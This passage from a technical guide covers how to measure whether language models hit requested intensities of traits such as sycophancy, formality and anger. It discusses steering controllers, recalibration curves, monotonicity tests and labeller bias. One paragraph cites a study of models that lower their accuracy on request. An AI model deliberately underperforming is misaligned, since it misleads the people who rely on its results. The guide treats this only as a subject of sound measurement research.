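Whether this matters depends on the use. Model A may suit a researcher who wants a collection of responses with an average sycophancy of 50, but probably not if the collection needs to contain moderate responses. Someone who requests one moderately formal email needs that email to be moderately formal, whatever the average is.

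A plot can show the spread at each target with a bar or a full distribution. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) combined each of nine prompted levels of five personality traits with 50 short biographies. It plotted the full distribution of questionnaire scores at each level, so a reader could see how much the scores at neighboring levels overlapped.

Jin and colleagues publish a few single answers with their scores, and these can be far from the averages. In one case, a version of their control for Llama-3.1-8B responds to a user who thinks smartphones have made people worse at dealing with boredom:

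| Requested sycophancy | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten questions | 10.2 | 38.1 | 60.8 | 78.2 |
| One answer to the smartphone question | 14.6 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |

The averages rise in fairly even steps with an error of 3.6. The single answers jump once and then stay level, with an average error of about 20. Jin and colleagues chose their examples for readability, so this one doesn't show how large the typical spread is. They also state that their targets apply to averages, not individual answers.

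In *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead try to bring each individual output's score close to the target. Their objective is the left side of the equation above, with scores rescaled from 0 to 1. A small network predicts the final score from the unfinished text, and at each step the method adjusts the model's activations to bring that prediction closer to the target.

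One study requested scores for five attributes at once, for example 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, and measured the total gap between the requested and realized scores. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average total gap was 2.19 with no control, 2.17 with the scores written in the prompt, and 2.16 with the study's own method. Although the gap barely changed, the share of responses that matched all five scores was higher with the method (8.0%) than with prompting (5.4%). Across eight combinations of model, dataset and target, the method's share ranged from 6.6% to 30.7%. These percentages exclude responses that matched before any intervention, so they understate how often the final output matches the target.

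The exact-match rates are also low partly because all five scores must match. If each attribute matched 60% of the time, independently of the others, all five would match only 7.8% of the time. An exact-match rate for five attributes is therefore hard to compare with an error for a single attribute.

### The smooth-control study of 2024

Zhou and colleagues tested ten levels of five attributes, some of which, such as anger and formality, have no natural unit. They measured conciseness by counting words and built a scale for the other four attributes from comparisons.

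GPT-4 read two responses and picked the one with more of the attribute. An Elo rating system, best known from chess, then turned many such choices into one number per response. The difference d between two ratings determines how often the higher-rated response should win:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A difference of 100 points corresponds to 64%. Comparing every pair would have taken too many comparisons, so Zhou and colleagues first rated a library of 300 sentences thoroughly, then compared each new response with library sentences of similar rating. In a simulation, this method reached similar accuracy to other strategies with as few as a third of the comparisons.

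For anger, they sorted sentences into ten groups about 140 points apart. "I respect your opinion" is from the fourth group and "I won't tolerate this madness!" is from the tenth. By the formula, a typical sentence beats one from the group below only 69% of the time, so neighboring groups are not easy to tell apart.

To check the ratings, the researchers asked people to choose between two sentences whose ratings differed by various amounts. The share of people who chose the higher-rated sentence was close to the share the formula predicts. The agreement was worse with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

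The ideal rating for control value c, with n values in total, lies on a straight line between a minimum and a maximum that the researchers set for each attribute by inspecting the library:

r*(c) = R_min + c/(n − 1) · (R_max − R_min).

Their first measure, Mean-MAE, is how far the average rating at each control value falls from r*(c). The second, Mean-STD, is the standard deviation of the ratings at each control value, averaged over the control values. Models A and B in the invented example would have a perfect Mean-MAE and a poor Mean-STD.

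The text describes Mean-MAE as an average over the control values, but the printed formula is a sum. With ten values, the two differ by a factor of ten. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods, but it matters when judging whether an error is large. The published values, mostly between 0.3 and 4, are too small to be Elo points and presumably use steps of the ten-level scale. If they are averages in those units, a model that ignored the target and always produced the middle of the range would score 2.5, which is better than Mistral 7B's 3.70 for understandability.

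Zhou and colleagues controlled the text either by prompting with a phrase for each level, such as "slightly irritated", or by representation editing, a form of activation steering. They could apply representation editing only to three open models (Mistral 7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2), which gives 15 comparisons of the two methods over five attributes. Prompting had the lower Mean-MAE in 12 and the lower Mean-STD in 11. The main exception was conciseness, where representation editing had a third to a fifth of the spread of prompting on all three models.

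The researchers also suggest that larger models may be worse at smooth control, but their results are mixed. With prompting, the 70B version of Llama 2 had a larger error than the 7B version for anger, happiness and formality, but a smaller error for understandability and conciseness. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the study's method is more useful today than its rankings.

The phrases themselves had a large effect. For each attribute, Zhou and colleagues collected 20 candidate phrases, tried them on a separate set of questions, and kept the sequence of ten that worked best for each model. They then repeated the test with phrases chosen on the other models, and with one list of adverbs, from "extremely not" to "extremely", for every attribute. The Mean-MAE for GPT-4 was:

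| Phrases | Anger | Happiness | Formality | Understandability | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Chosen on other models | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 2.30 | 1.63 |
| Same adverbs for all attributes | 1.00 | 1.76 | 1.75 | 2.01 | 7.17 |

Every row uses the same model, so much of the error in the lower rows comes from a poor match between phrases and levels. The best phrase for getting formality level 3 was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B. A user could not have guessed this from the ordinary meaning of the words.

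### Reading the curve backwards

Choosing phrases by their measured effect is a coarse form of recalibration. The tester measures what each request produces, then uses the one that produces the desired level. If the control is a continuous number, the tester can fit a curve to the measurements and use it to find the number to request for a desired level.

Jin and colleagues did this for seven traits: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, optimistic, impolite, humorous and apathetic. Their controller, a small network that changes a model's activations during generation, takes a description of the trait and a strength setting, T. The training responses expressed the traits but came with no requested scores, so a given T does not correspond to a fixed level of behavior. An average sycophancy of 40 required a T of 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.11 on Qwen3-8B and 0.30 on Gemma-3-4B.

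They started with 20 questions per trait and assigned ten to calibration and ten to testing. On the calibration questions, they generated ten answers per question at each of 13 settings, from T = 0 to T = 3, and had GPT-4.1-mini score them. To the average scores they fitted a curve that never falls, using isotonic regression (which finds the non-decreasing values closest to the data), and connected the fitted points with straight lines. For a requested score r, they chose

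T*(r) = the smallest T at which the fitted curve reaches r.

If r was outside the range of the fitted curve, they marked the request as unreachable before running the test. They fixed the chosen settings for all other requests and generated ten answers to each of the ten test questions.

The test questions need to be separate from the calibration questions. The curve is fitted to follow the calibration averages closely, so testing on the same questions would mostly show how well it fits its own data. Testing on new questions shows whether the settings carry over.

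With four targets for each of seven traits, there were 28 requests per model:

| Model | Targeting error | 95% interval | Reachable requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 22 of 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 5.5 to 11.1 | 20 of 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.7 | 4.1 to 8.7 | 14 of 28 |

Each error is the gap between the target and the mean score of 100 answers, averaged over the reachable requests. The Qwen sycophancy curve has an error of 3.55, which is lower than most. On the same model, requesting a hallucinating score of 80 gave 61.3, and requesting an evil score of 40 gave 23.9.

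The size of the error also varies with the target. On Llama, it averages 10.2 points at target 20 and 3.0 at target 80. Four of the six reachable requests for 20 gave scores between 9 and 11, about half the target.

With only ten questions in each set, some of the error may come from which questions ended up in which set. Suppose, for illustration, that the true average scores of single questions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of a ten-question average is then 20/√10 = 6.3 points. The calibration and test averages each have this error, so their difference has a standard error of about 8.9 points, and the average absolute gap would be around 7 points even if the calibration were otherwise perfect. The published errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points could therefore be mostly noise from the choice of questions, and a larger set of questions would help settle this.

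### Targets out of reach

Across the three models, 56 of the 84 requests were reachable. Some traits never rose far enough to meet the target. Others started above it, and the controller can only add to a trait. Many models are already fairly optimistic, for example, and only one of the four optimism targets was reachable on each model. None of the hallucination targets was reachable on Gemma.

The targeting error leaves out requests for targets a method cannot reach, which can make the method look better than it is. For example, a method with a range of 55 to 65 might hit a target of 60 exactly but be unable to reach targets of 20, 40 and 80. Its error over reachable targets would be 0. A second method that reaches all four targets with an error of 5 at each would look worse, although it is far more useful. If the first method had to answer every request with its closest available level,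 it would give 55, 55, 60 and 65, with an average error of 16.25.

Gemma has the lowest error in the table and the fewest reachable requests, but its low error does not come from an easier set of requests. On the eleven requests reachable on all three models, Gemma still has the lowest error, at 4.6 against 5.6 for Qwen and 6.4 for Llama, though these differences are small compared with the intervals. A user of the Gemma controller would still find half of the requests unavailable.

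The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen controller further and tested it against an older steering method that adds a fixed direction to the activations. The controller's error was 6.2 on 11 of 12 requests, and the older method's was 8.2 on 9 of 12. They point out that the two errors cover different requests and so don't establish an advantage in accuracy. Three other models judged the two methods on 17 shared requests for Llama, and their judgments showed no clear difference in targeting error.

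Counting every unreachable request as a large error would create a different distortion, because the result would depend on how many extreme targets the tester happened to include. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (2026), a study of models that lower their accuracy on request, marks targets below the lowest attainable accuracy as out of range. A report can give the targeting error over reachable requests, the number of reachable requests and the range itself, and compare methods only on requests that both can reach. (Jin and colleagues also report how many of the reachable requests gave intelligible text on average: 19 for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 13 for Gemma.)

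### What recalibration can repair

If f is continuous and always rises, each outcome in its range corresponds to exactly one target, so a user who wants the outcome r can request the target t for which f(t) = r. On the Qwen sycophancy line, for example, a user who wants 20 solves 20 = −8.8 + 1.11t and requests about 26. The method works just as well for a curve that is far from the diagonal or strongly bent, so a large targeting error on an ordered curve may be easy to correct.

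A conversion table cannot correct a flat curve. If every target gives an outcome of 50, no target will give 70. A nearly flat curve is hard to correct because an error of e in the measured outcome becomes an error of e divided by the slope in the chosen target. With a slope of 0.05, a measurement error of 1 point shifts the chosen target by 20 points.

The researchers who studied lowered accuracy draw the same distinction. An open model with 4 billion parameters missed the accuracy it was asked for by 47.1 points on average, and they do not treat that miss as a calibration error that a user could correct by inverting a curve. With a control built by fine-tuning, the average miss was 1.9 points for requests within the control's range.

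A curve with a jump is harder to classify. Suppose the model accepts only whole-number targets, and target 2 gives an average of 0.5 while target 3 gives 2.9. No single target gives an average of 1.7, but a user can get one by requesting 2 for half of the outputs and 3 for the other half. This corrects the mean without bringing any individual output closer to 1.7. A tester who looks only at a recalibrated model's averages would miss this, so the report should also show the spread of the outputs.

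Each conversion table applies to only one version of a model. Further training of the Qwen controller changed the setting for a sycophancy of 60 from T = 1.49 to T = 0.87. Jin and colleagues did not test the old settings on the new version. But the new version averaged 80.6 at T = 1.18, so the old setting would probably have produced a score above 80 for a request of 60.

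## How can one test that the outcome rises with the target?

Recalibration works only on a curve that rises, and a sweep gives only an estimate of the curve. Chance can put a dip in a rising curve or hide a dip that is really there. Take an invented sweep with five targets:

| Declared target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The average outcomes rise overall but drop by 0.3 between targets 3 and 4. This result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the hypothesis the tester chose.

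### Trend, steps and reversals

A significance test rejects a null hypothesis if the data would be improbable under it, usually with a probability below 5%. Rejection counts as evidence for the alternative. Let f₁ to f₅ be the true average outcomes, and let a step be the difference between two neighbouring averages.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Is there any upward trend? | f₁ = f₂ = … = f₅ | f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ f₅, with at least one rise |
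| Does every step rise? | At least one step is zero or negative | Every step is positive |
| Is there a reversal? | No step is negative | At least one step is negative |

Monotonicity is the null hypothesis in the last row, so data can contradict it but can't establish it. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, study the same problem in finance, where theories predict that average returns rise with risk. They point out that a test may fail to find a reversal because the data are few or noisy, or the curve is flat.

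A tester who wants positive evidence therefore has to try to show the stronger claim, that the outcome rises at every step. Romano and Wolf (2013) do this in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, and add that it is unclear how one could set up a test to establish the weaker claim.

The null and alternative hypotheses of a trend test do not cover every possible curve. A curve that rises, dips and rises again satisfies neither, yet the test will often reject the null for it.

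### Counting pairs in the right order

Kendall's tau measures how well two orderings agree. For a sweep, the tester compares every pair of levels and counts the pairs in which the higher target has the higher average (C) and those in which it has the lower one (D). Then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D),

which runs from −1 to 1. The example has ten pairs. Only targets 3 and 4 are out of order, so tau = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

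If the target had no effect, all 120 orders of the five averages would be equally likely. One of them has no pair out of order and four have exactly one, so the probability of a tau of 0.8 or more is 5/120, or 4.2%. The trend is therefore significant at the 5% level even with one step in the wrong direction.

Five averages are a poor summary of hundreds of outputs. The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which its two inventors proposed independently in the 1950s, applies the same counting to single outputs. For each pair of levels, the tester takes every combination of one output from the lower target and one from the higher, and counts how often the higher target has the higher score. (A tie counts as half.) The statistic T is the total over all pairs of levels. With nᵢ outputs at level i, N outputs in all and no ties, T has these values when the target has no effect:

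mean = (N² − Σ nᵢ²) / 4

variance = [N²(2N + 3) − Σ nᵢ²(2nᵢ + 3)] / 72.

Ten outputs at each of five levels give 1,000 combinations. With no trend, T has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 58.5. Suppose 75 of the 100 combinations are in order for nine of the pairs of levels, but only 30 of 100 are for targets 3 and 4. T is then 705, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The trend is highly significant even though the outputs at target 4 tend to score below those at target 3.

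Terpstra (1952), in *The Asymptotic Normality and Consistency of Kendall's Test Against Trend*, proved which curves the test detects. Let nᵢ be the number of outputs at level i, and let eᵢⱼ be 2P − 1, where P is the probability that an output at level i scores below one at a higher level j. As the data grow, the probability of rejecting the null approaches 1 if the sum of nᵢ·nⱼ·eᵢⱼ over all pairs of levels is positive and stays away from zero. If the significance level is strict enough, this holds for no other alternatives. The test can therefore reject the null even when the curve reverses, because the positive terms can outweigh the negative ones.

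The Jonckheere–Terpstra test assumes independent outputs, as when each target has its own prompts. In a crossed design, differences between prompts would count as noise. Page's test avoids this by ranking the levels within each prompt. If a prompt has several samples at each target, the tester averages them first. With k levels, the lowest outcome gets rank 1 and the highest gets rank k. Adding up the ranks at level j over all prompts gives Rⱼ, and the statistic is

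L = 1·R₁ + 2·R₂ + … + k·Rₖ.

With five levels and n prompts, L has a mean of 45n and a variance of 25n if all orders are equally likely. A prompt in perfect order adds 55 to L, and one with a single swap between neighbours adds 54.

If target 4 scores below target 3 on all 20 prompts in a sweep, but scores otherwise rise with the target, the data are overwhelming evidence of both an upward trend and a reversal. L is 20 × 54 = 1,080, which is eight standard deviations above its expected value of 900 (the standard deviation is 22.4). If targets 3 and 4 were equivalent, the probability of target 4 scoring lower on all 20 prompts would be about one in a million.

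*The Page test is not a trend test* (Stadler, 2017) shows with simulations that the Page test can give a significant result even when the outcome does not rise steadily across levels. Each dataset has ten levels and four repetitions, which correspond to four prompts in a sweep. When only the lowest level differs from the rest and the other nine are in random order, the test is significant about half the time. With ten repetitions, this rises to 88%. In another simulation, the outcome jumps after the third level and then falls at each of the remaining six steps. The test still gives a significant increase in 98.8% of the datasets.

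In that last design, 21 of the 45 pairs of levels are always in order and 21 are always out of order. The order of the other three is random, so tau averages zero. Page's test still detects a trend because L gives more weight to levels that are far apart. Two standard trend tests can give different results on the same data, which is a reason to choose one before running the sweep.

The crudest trend test compares only the top and bottom levels and ignores those in between. Patton and Timmermann found that US Treasury bills with 11 months to maturity earned significantly more on average than those with two months, but bills with ten months earned less on average than those with nine. Using their own test, designed to detect a rise at every step, they found no support for one.

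### Testing every step

Romano and Wolf's simplest test of every step uses ordinary t-statistics. The tester divides each estimated step by its standard error, which in a crossed design comes from the differences within prompts. If the smallest ratio exceeds 1.645, the usual one-sided threshold in large samples, the tester concludes that the outcome rises at every step.

Testing several steps requires no correction here. The conclusion that the outcome rises at every step is wrong only if at least one step is flat or negative. That step has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test, however steep the others are, so the chance that every step passes is also at most 5%.

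Requiring every step to pass reduces power, the chance of detecting a rise that exists. If every true step is 2.5 standard errors, each one passes with a probability of about 80%. If the four steps were independent, all four would pass only 42% of the time, and each true step would have to be about 3.25 standard errors to raise that to 80%. With 200 prompts and four samples at each target, the invented variances used earlier gave a standard error of 0.084 for a step, so each true step would have to be about 0.27.

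Our example fails this test because one estimated step is negative. Testing more prompts could change that result only if the estimate became positive.

Patton and Timmermann's test also uses the smallest step, but it has a different null hypothesis, that no step rises. Curves with some rising and some flat or falling steps then belong to neither hypothesis. Romano and Wolf show what can go wrong. Suppose the four estimated steps are independent. If all the true steps are zero, the threshold c has to satisfy

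P(one step exceeds c)⁴ = 0.05,

so each step exceeds it with a probability of 0.05^(1/4) = 47%, and c is only 0.07 standard errors. Now let three true steps be very steep and the fourth flat. The steep ones pass easily, and the test wrongly concludes that every step rises 47% of the time. With ten steps, nine rising and one flat, Romano and Wolf's simulations gave a wrong conclusion in up to about 70% of datasets.

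Patton and Timmermann's simulations hardly showed this problem, probably because they concentrated on patterns with clear declines. The risk is greatest when a step is flat or nearly flat, and it grows as the correlation between the estimated steps falls. Neighbouring steps in a sweep are usually negatively correlated. For example, if the average at target 3 is high by chance, the step before it looks larger and the step after it looks smaller. Romano and Wolf's hypotheses are therefore safer for a target sweep.

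### Is the dip real?

The averages 4.6 and 4.3 don't reveal whether the true curve falls, because they carry no information about noise. With the earlier invented variances and four samples per prompt at each target, the answer changes with the number of prompts:

| | 20 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated step from target 3 to 4 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.265 | 0.084 |
| Step divided by standard error | −1.1 | −3.6 |
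| 95% interval for the step | −0.85 to 0.25 | −0.46 to −0.14 |

With 20 prompts, the true step could well be positive. With 200, it is very probably negative.

The tester picked this step after seeing that it was the negative one, and with four steps there were four chances for an accidental dip. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of steps. Each step then has to fall below −2.24 standard errors to count as a reversal. The dip passes that threshold with 200 prompts and misses it with 20. (A correction is needed here, unlike in the test of every step, because a single accidental result is enough for a wrong conclusion.)

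A test of this kind can miss real reversals. *A constrained regression model for an ordinal response with ordinal predictors* (2018) applies a similar test, using Bonferroni intervals, to 1,000 simulated datasets in which two predictors had non-monotonic effects. The test rejected monotonicity in 84.9% of datasets for one predictor and 84.5% for the other, so it missed each effect about 15% of the time.

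Patton and Timmermann suggest running two tests with opposite null hypotheses and reading the results together. If one test shows that every step rises and the other finds no significant reversal, the evidence for a rising curve is strong. If there is a significant reversal and no evidence that every step rises, the evidence against a rising curve is strong. If neither test rejects its null, the data are too weak to decide, as in the 20-prompt version of the example.

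### Fitting the best rising curve

Testing each step separately can miss a gradual decline in which no single step is significant. Order-restricted tests instead use all the levels together. *Two Sample Order Free Trend Inference with an Application in Plant Physiology* (2016) traces these tests to papers Bartholomew published in 1959. The tests depend on isotonic regression, which Jin and colleagues used for their calibration curves.

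The standard method is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The tester goes through the averages from left to right. Whenever a value is lower than the one before it, the tester replaces both with their mean, weighted by the number of observations, and then checks whether the new value is lower than the one before that. In the example, 4.6 and 4.3 become 4.45 each. This lies between 3.4 and 6.0, so the algorithm is finished:

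| Declared target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Isotonic fit | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.45 | 4.45 | 6.0 |

If the fourth average had been 2.0, pooling it with 4.6 would have given 3.3. This is below the 3.4 at target 2, so all three would have been pooled to 3.33.

A calibration curve fitted this way never falls, even where the measurements do, so it is not evidence that the true curve is monotonic. The equal values in a pooled stretch are only the best available guess if the curve is assumed not to fall, so they are not evidence that the two targets have equal effects.

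The distance between the data and the fit is informative, however. In the example, the squared distances from the five averages add up to 8.388 for a flat line at 4.08 and only 0.045 for the isotonic fit. Order-restricted tests use these sums in two ways.

*Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) tests the null hypothesis of equal means against monotonic means. For the example, the test would use the improvement from the flat line to the isotonic fit, which is very large at 8.343. This trend test assumes that the curve does not reverse. When Patton and Timmermann simulated a test of this type on curves that do reverse, it rejected the null far too often.

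Wolak's test has monotonicity as its null hypothesis and uses the remaining misfit, 0.045. Dividing this by the noise variance of each average, after removing the differences between prompts, gives 1.3 with 20 prompts (variance 0.035) and 12.9 with 200 (variance 0.0035). Under the reference distribution, a mixture of chi-squared distributions, a misfit at least this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.65 with 20 prompts and 0.005 with 200. Researchers call several of these procedures a "monotonicity test", so a report should state the test's null and alternative hypotheses.

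Isotonic methods can also help locate where the target starts to have an effect. *An Algorithm to Estimate Monotone Normal Means* (2008) uses such estimates to find the minimum effective dose, which is the lowest dose with a detectable effect. The equivalent in a sweep is the lowest target whose outcome is detectably higher than the outcome at the bottom target. This method also assumes that the outcome never falls as the target rises.

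### Are the steps equal?

A test of proportionality usually starts with the least-squares line, which for the example has a slope of 0.87:

| Declared target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome | 2.10 | 3.40 | 4.60 | 4.30 | 6.00 |
| Fitted line | 2.34 | 3.21 | 4.08 | 4.95 | 5.82 |
| Difference | −0.24 | 0.19 | 0.52 | −0.65 | 0.18 |

The correlation between target and average outcome is 0.95, even though the average outcome changes unevenly from one target to the next, by 1.3, 1.2, −0.3 and 1.7. As Romano and Wolf note, a test of the slope is the simplest and most powerful way to show a rise if the relation is known to be linear. The slope test can't show that the relation is linear.

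A lack-of-fit test checks this directly. It compares the scatter of the averages around the line with the scatter that noise alone would produce. The squared differences in the table add up to 0.819. Five averages minus the two numbers that define a line leave three degrees of freedom, so the statistic is

F = (0.819 / 3) / noise variance.

The test statistic equals 7.8 with 20 prompts and 78 with 200, and values above about 2.7 are significant at the 5% level. Even the smaller sweep therefore shows that the curve is not straight, although it can't show that the curve reverses.

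If a lack-of-fit test finds nothing, that is again weak evidence, because a small sweep may miss a large bend. An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of proportion. Before running the sweep, the tester fixes a band within which the slope would count as close enough to the desired value, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. The null hypothesis is that the true slope lies outside the band, and the tester rejects it if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside. (The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each edge of the band.)

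If the noise is the same at every level, the interval in the example is 0.77 to 0.97 with 20 prompts and 0.84 to 0.90 with 200. The larger sweep passes despite its significant reversal because the slope only describes the average rise. For a claim about equal steps, the band has to apply to each step. A tester might require every step to lie between 0.7 and 1.3, in which case the drop of 0.3 and the rise of 1.7 would both fail. If every step has to pass its own equivalence test, the tester doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, for the same reason as in Romano and Wolf's test.

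If a tester rejects the straight line, the next step is to find a better description. Stadler recommends deciding in advance what shape to expect, such as a steady rise or a rise to a ceiling, and comparing models of those shapes. A common model for a rise to a ceiling in pharmacology is the Emax curve,

f(t) = E₀ + Emax · t / (T₅₀ + t),

where E₀ is the outcome at a target of 0, Emax is the largest possible increase, and T₅₀ is the target that produces half of it. With E₀ = 1, Emax = 4 and T₅₀ = 2, targets of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 give outcomes of 1.0, 3.0, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.2. Every step rises and tau is 1, but more than 60% of the total increase comes in the first step.

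At targets far below T₅₀, the Emax curve is almost a straight line, so a sweep that covers only low targets can make a saturating response look proportional. The sweep also needs enough levels to check the fit. The Emax curve has three parameters, so five targets leave two degrees of freedom, and a version with an exponent, which allows an S shape, leaves one. Because an Emax curve with a positive Emax always rises, fitting one to our example would smooth out the reversal, as isotonic regression does.

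None of this is meaningful if the outcome score is only ordinal, like the HelpSteer2 ratings. On an ordinal scale, anyone may relabel the scores as long as they keep the order. Outcomes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at five successive targets form a straight line, but squaring them gives 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, where the last step is three times the first. The outputs have not changed, and the ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either set of labels.

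Relabelling can even reverse the order of two averages. Suppose half of the outputs at the lower target score 1 and half score 4, while every output at the higher target scores 3. The averages are 2.5 and 3.0. Relabelling 4 as 10 changes them to 5.5 and 3.0. The averages rise under every relabelling only if a higher target never lowers the share of outputs at or above any score. With ordinal scores, the tester should therefore report these shares too. Ordinal regression can model them directly, without assuming equal distances between scores.

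A claim that the outcome rises in proportion to the target requires an outcome measured in meaningful units, such as word counts. The Elo ratings of Zhou and colleagues also qualify in a limited sense, because a 100-point difference means the same odds of winning a comparison anywhere on the scale. However, equal steps in rating are equal steps in the log-odds of winning, which may not match what a reader would call equal steps in anger.

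### When most prompts do not respond

A perfectly straight average curve can come from prompts that behave very differently. In this invented sweep of 100 prompts, 20 respond strongly to the target and 80 don't respond at all:

| Declared target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive prompts (20%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unresponsive prompts (80%) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

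In the table, the average rises by 0.2 per level because the control works fully on one prompt in five and does nothing on the others. The averages would be the same if every prompt rose by 0.2 per level, which would give a user a weak but dependable control. Neither tests on the averages nor Page's test can separate these cases. If the unresponsive prompts have random ranks, the expected value of Page's L is four standard deviations above its mean under the null hypothesis, so the trend is significant.

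The simplest remedy is to fit a separate line for each prompt and plot the distribution of the 100 slopes. Sampling noise widens this distribution. If repeated outputs for a prompt at one target have a variance of 1 and the tester draws four at each target, each prompt's slope has a standard error of 0.16, which is small enough to tell slopes of 0 and 1 apart easily. The estimated slopes in the table's example then have a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with about 0.16 if every true slope were 0.2. With one sample at each target, the standard error doubles to 0.32 and the estimates for the two groups start to overlap.

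A mixed model separates real differences between prompts from sampling noise in a single calculation. For output s of prompt i at target t, it assumes

outcome = (a + uᵢ) + (b + vᵢ) · t + noise.

Here a and b are the average intercept and slope, uᵢ is how much higher or lower prompt i scores in general, and vᵢ is how much its slope differs from the average. The estimated variance of vᵢ measures how much the effect of the target varies between prompts.

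Leaving out vᵢ makes the average slope look too precise. In the example, fitting a model without vᵢ to each prompt's averages gives the slope of 0.2 a standard error of about 0.025 instead of the correct 0.043. Including vᵢ corrects the standard error, but the model may still misdescribe how the slopes vary, because mixed models usually assume that slopes follow a normal distribution. The true slopes in the example have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A normal distribution with those values would put 31% of slopes below zero, but no prompt in the example has a negative slope. The tester should therefore look at a plot of the individual slopes as well as the fitted variance.

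Bootstrapping over prompts makes no assumption about the shape of this distribution. The tester draws 100 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 100 in the sweep and keeps each drawn prompt's outcomes at every target. The tester then recomputes the averages, steps and slope, repeats the draw several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the slopes as an interval. Romano and Wolf insist on keeping each unit's outcomes together because drawing the levels separately would destroy the correlation between them. If the prompts come from a few templates, the tester should draw whole templates.

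A bootstrap interval still describes the average, and some prompts may respond in the wrong direction even when the average rises. If the outcome rises by one point per level on 70% of prompts and falls by one point per level on the other 30%, the average slope is still positive, at 0.4.

Prompts whose outcome falls as the target rises are very hard to detect if each prompt runs at only one target. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) examines whether researchers can detect that a treatment may move some units the wrong way when they observe each unit either with or without it. Some tests have a little power, but every test has almost none against some violations, and no test becomes reliable against all violations as the population grows. In a crossed design, which runs every prompt at every target, repeated samples at each target show which way a prompt's average moves.

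A single prompt can have a negative estimated slope by chance. If every true slope is 0.2 and the standard error is 0.16, about 10% of the estimates will be negative. If all the true slopes were zero, testing 200 prompts separately for a negative slope at the 5% level could produce ten false alarms. The tester can generate fresh outputs for the prompts with significant negative slopes and keep only the reversals that appear again.

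## Who should score the outputs?

A statistical test of a sweep takes the scores as given, but each score depends on the evaluator as well as the output. An evaluator with the same biases as the labeller can make a target look more effective than it is. The labeller itself is the evaluator most likely to mislead, although it is also the most convenient, because it already exists, costs little to run and scores on the same scale as the targets.

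### How the labeller's errors turn into successes

Suppose a text has a true quality q, and the labeller gives it the score

L = q + b,

where b is the labeller's bias on that text. For example, b might be positive for long texts and negative for informal ones. Let q follow a normal distribution with mean μ, let b follow one with mean zero, and let the two be independent. A model trained on these labels learns to produce, at target t, the kind of text that had the label t. The average true quality of such text is

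E[q | L = t] = μ + ρ(t − μ), with ρ = var(q) / (var(q) + var(b)).

A text can get a high label by being good or by having features that the labeller overrates, and most texts with high labels have some of both. The fraction ρ is the part of a high label that comes from quality.

With var(q) = 1 and var(b) = 0.5, ρ is 0.67. Each extra point in the target raises true quality by two thirds of a point and the bias by the other third. If the labeller scores the outputs, it adds the bias back in, and its scores rise by a full point. An evaluator with half of the labeller's bias measures q + b/2, which gives a slope of 0.83. On a scale from 0 to 4 with μ = 2, the three curves are:

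| Declared target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored by the labeller | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scored with half the bias | 0.33 | 1.17 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.67 |
| True quality | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

The targeting error is zero when measured with the labeller's scores but 0.40 when measured with true quality. The true curve is still ordered and proportional, so the damage here is modest. But if var(q) were only 0.05, ρ would be 0.09 and the target would hardly affect quality, while the labeller's curve would still have a slope of 1.

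This result assumes that the model reproduces the labelled data faithfully, including the bias. If the model has learned its labels badly, even the labeller's curve will be too shallow, so that curve is worth plotting as a check on training. The result also assumes that the bias comes from a repeatable property of the text, such as its length or tone. If b varies randomly each time the labeller scores a text, the model cannot learn it, and the labeller's new scores have a slope of 0.67, the same as any other scorer's.

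A crossed sweep holds the prompts fixed, so the formula should use the variances among answers to the same prompt. If half of var(q) comes from differences between prompts and all of var(b) comes from differences between answers to the same prompt, the true slope in the sweep is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The assumption of normality matters most at the top of the scale. Suppose quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the labeller is exactly right about 99% of texts but overrates the other 1% by five points. Texts labelled 3 have an average quality of 2.45. Texts labelled 4 have an average quality of −0.74, because texts that good are so rare that most of those given the label are overrated. True quality therefore falls between labels 3 and 4, while the labeller's scores still rise in a straight line.

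### Optimizing against a labeller

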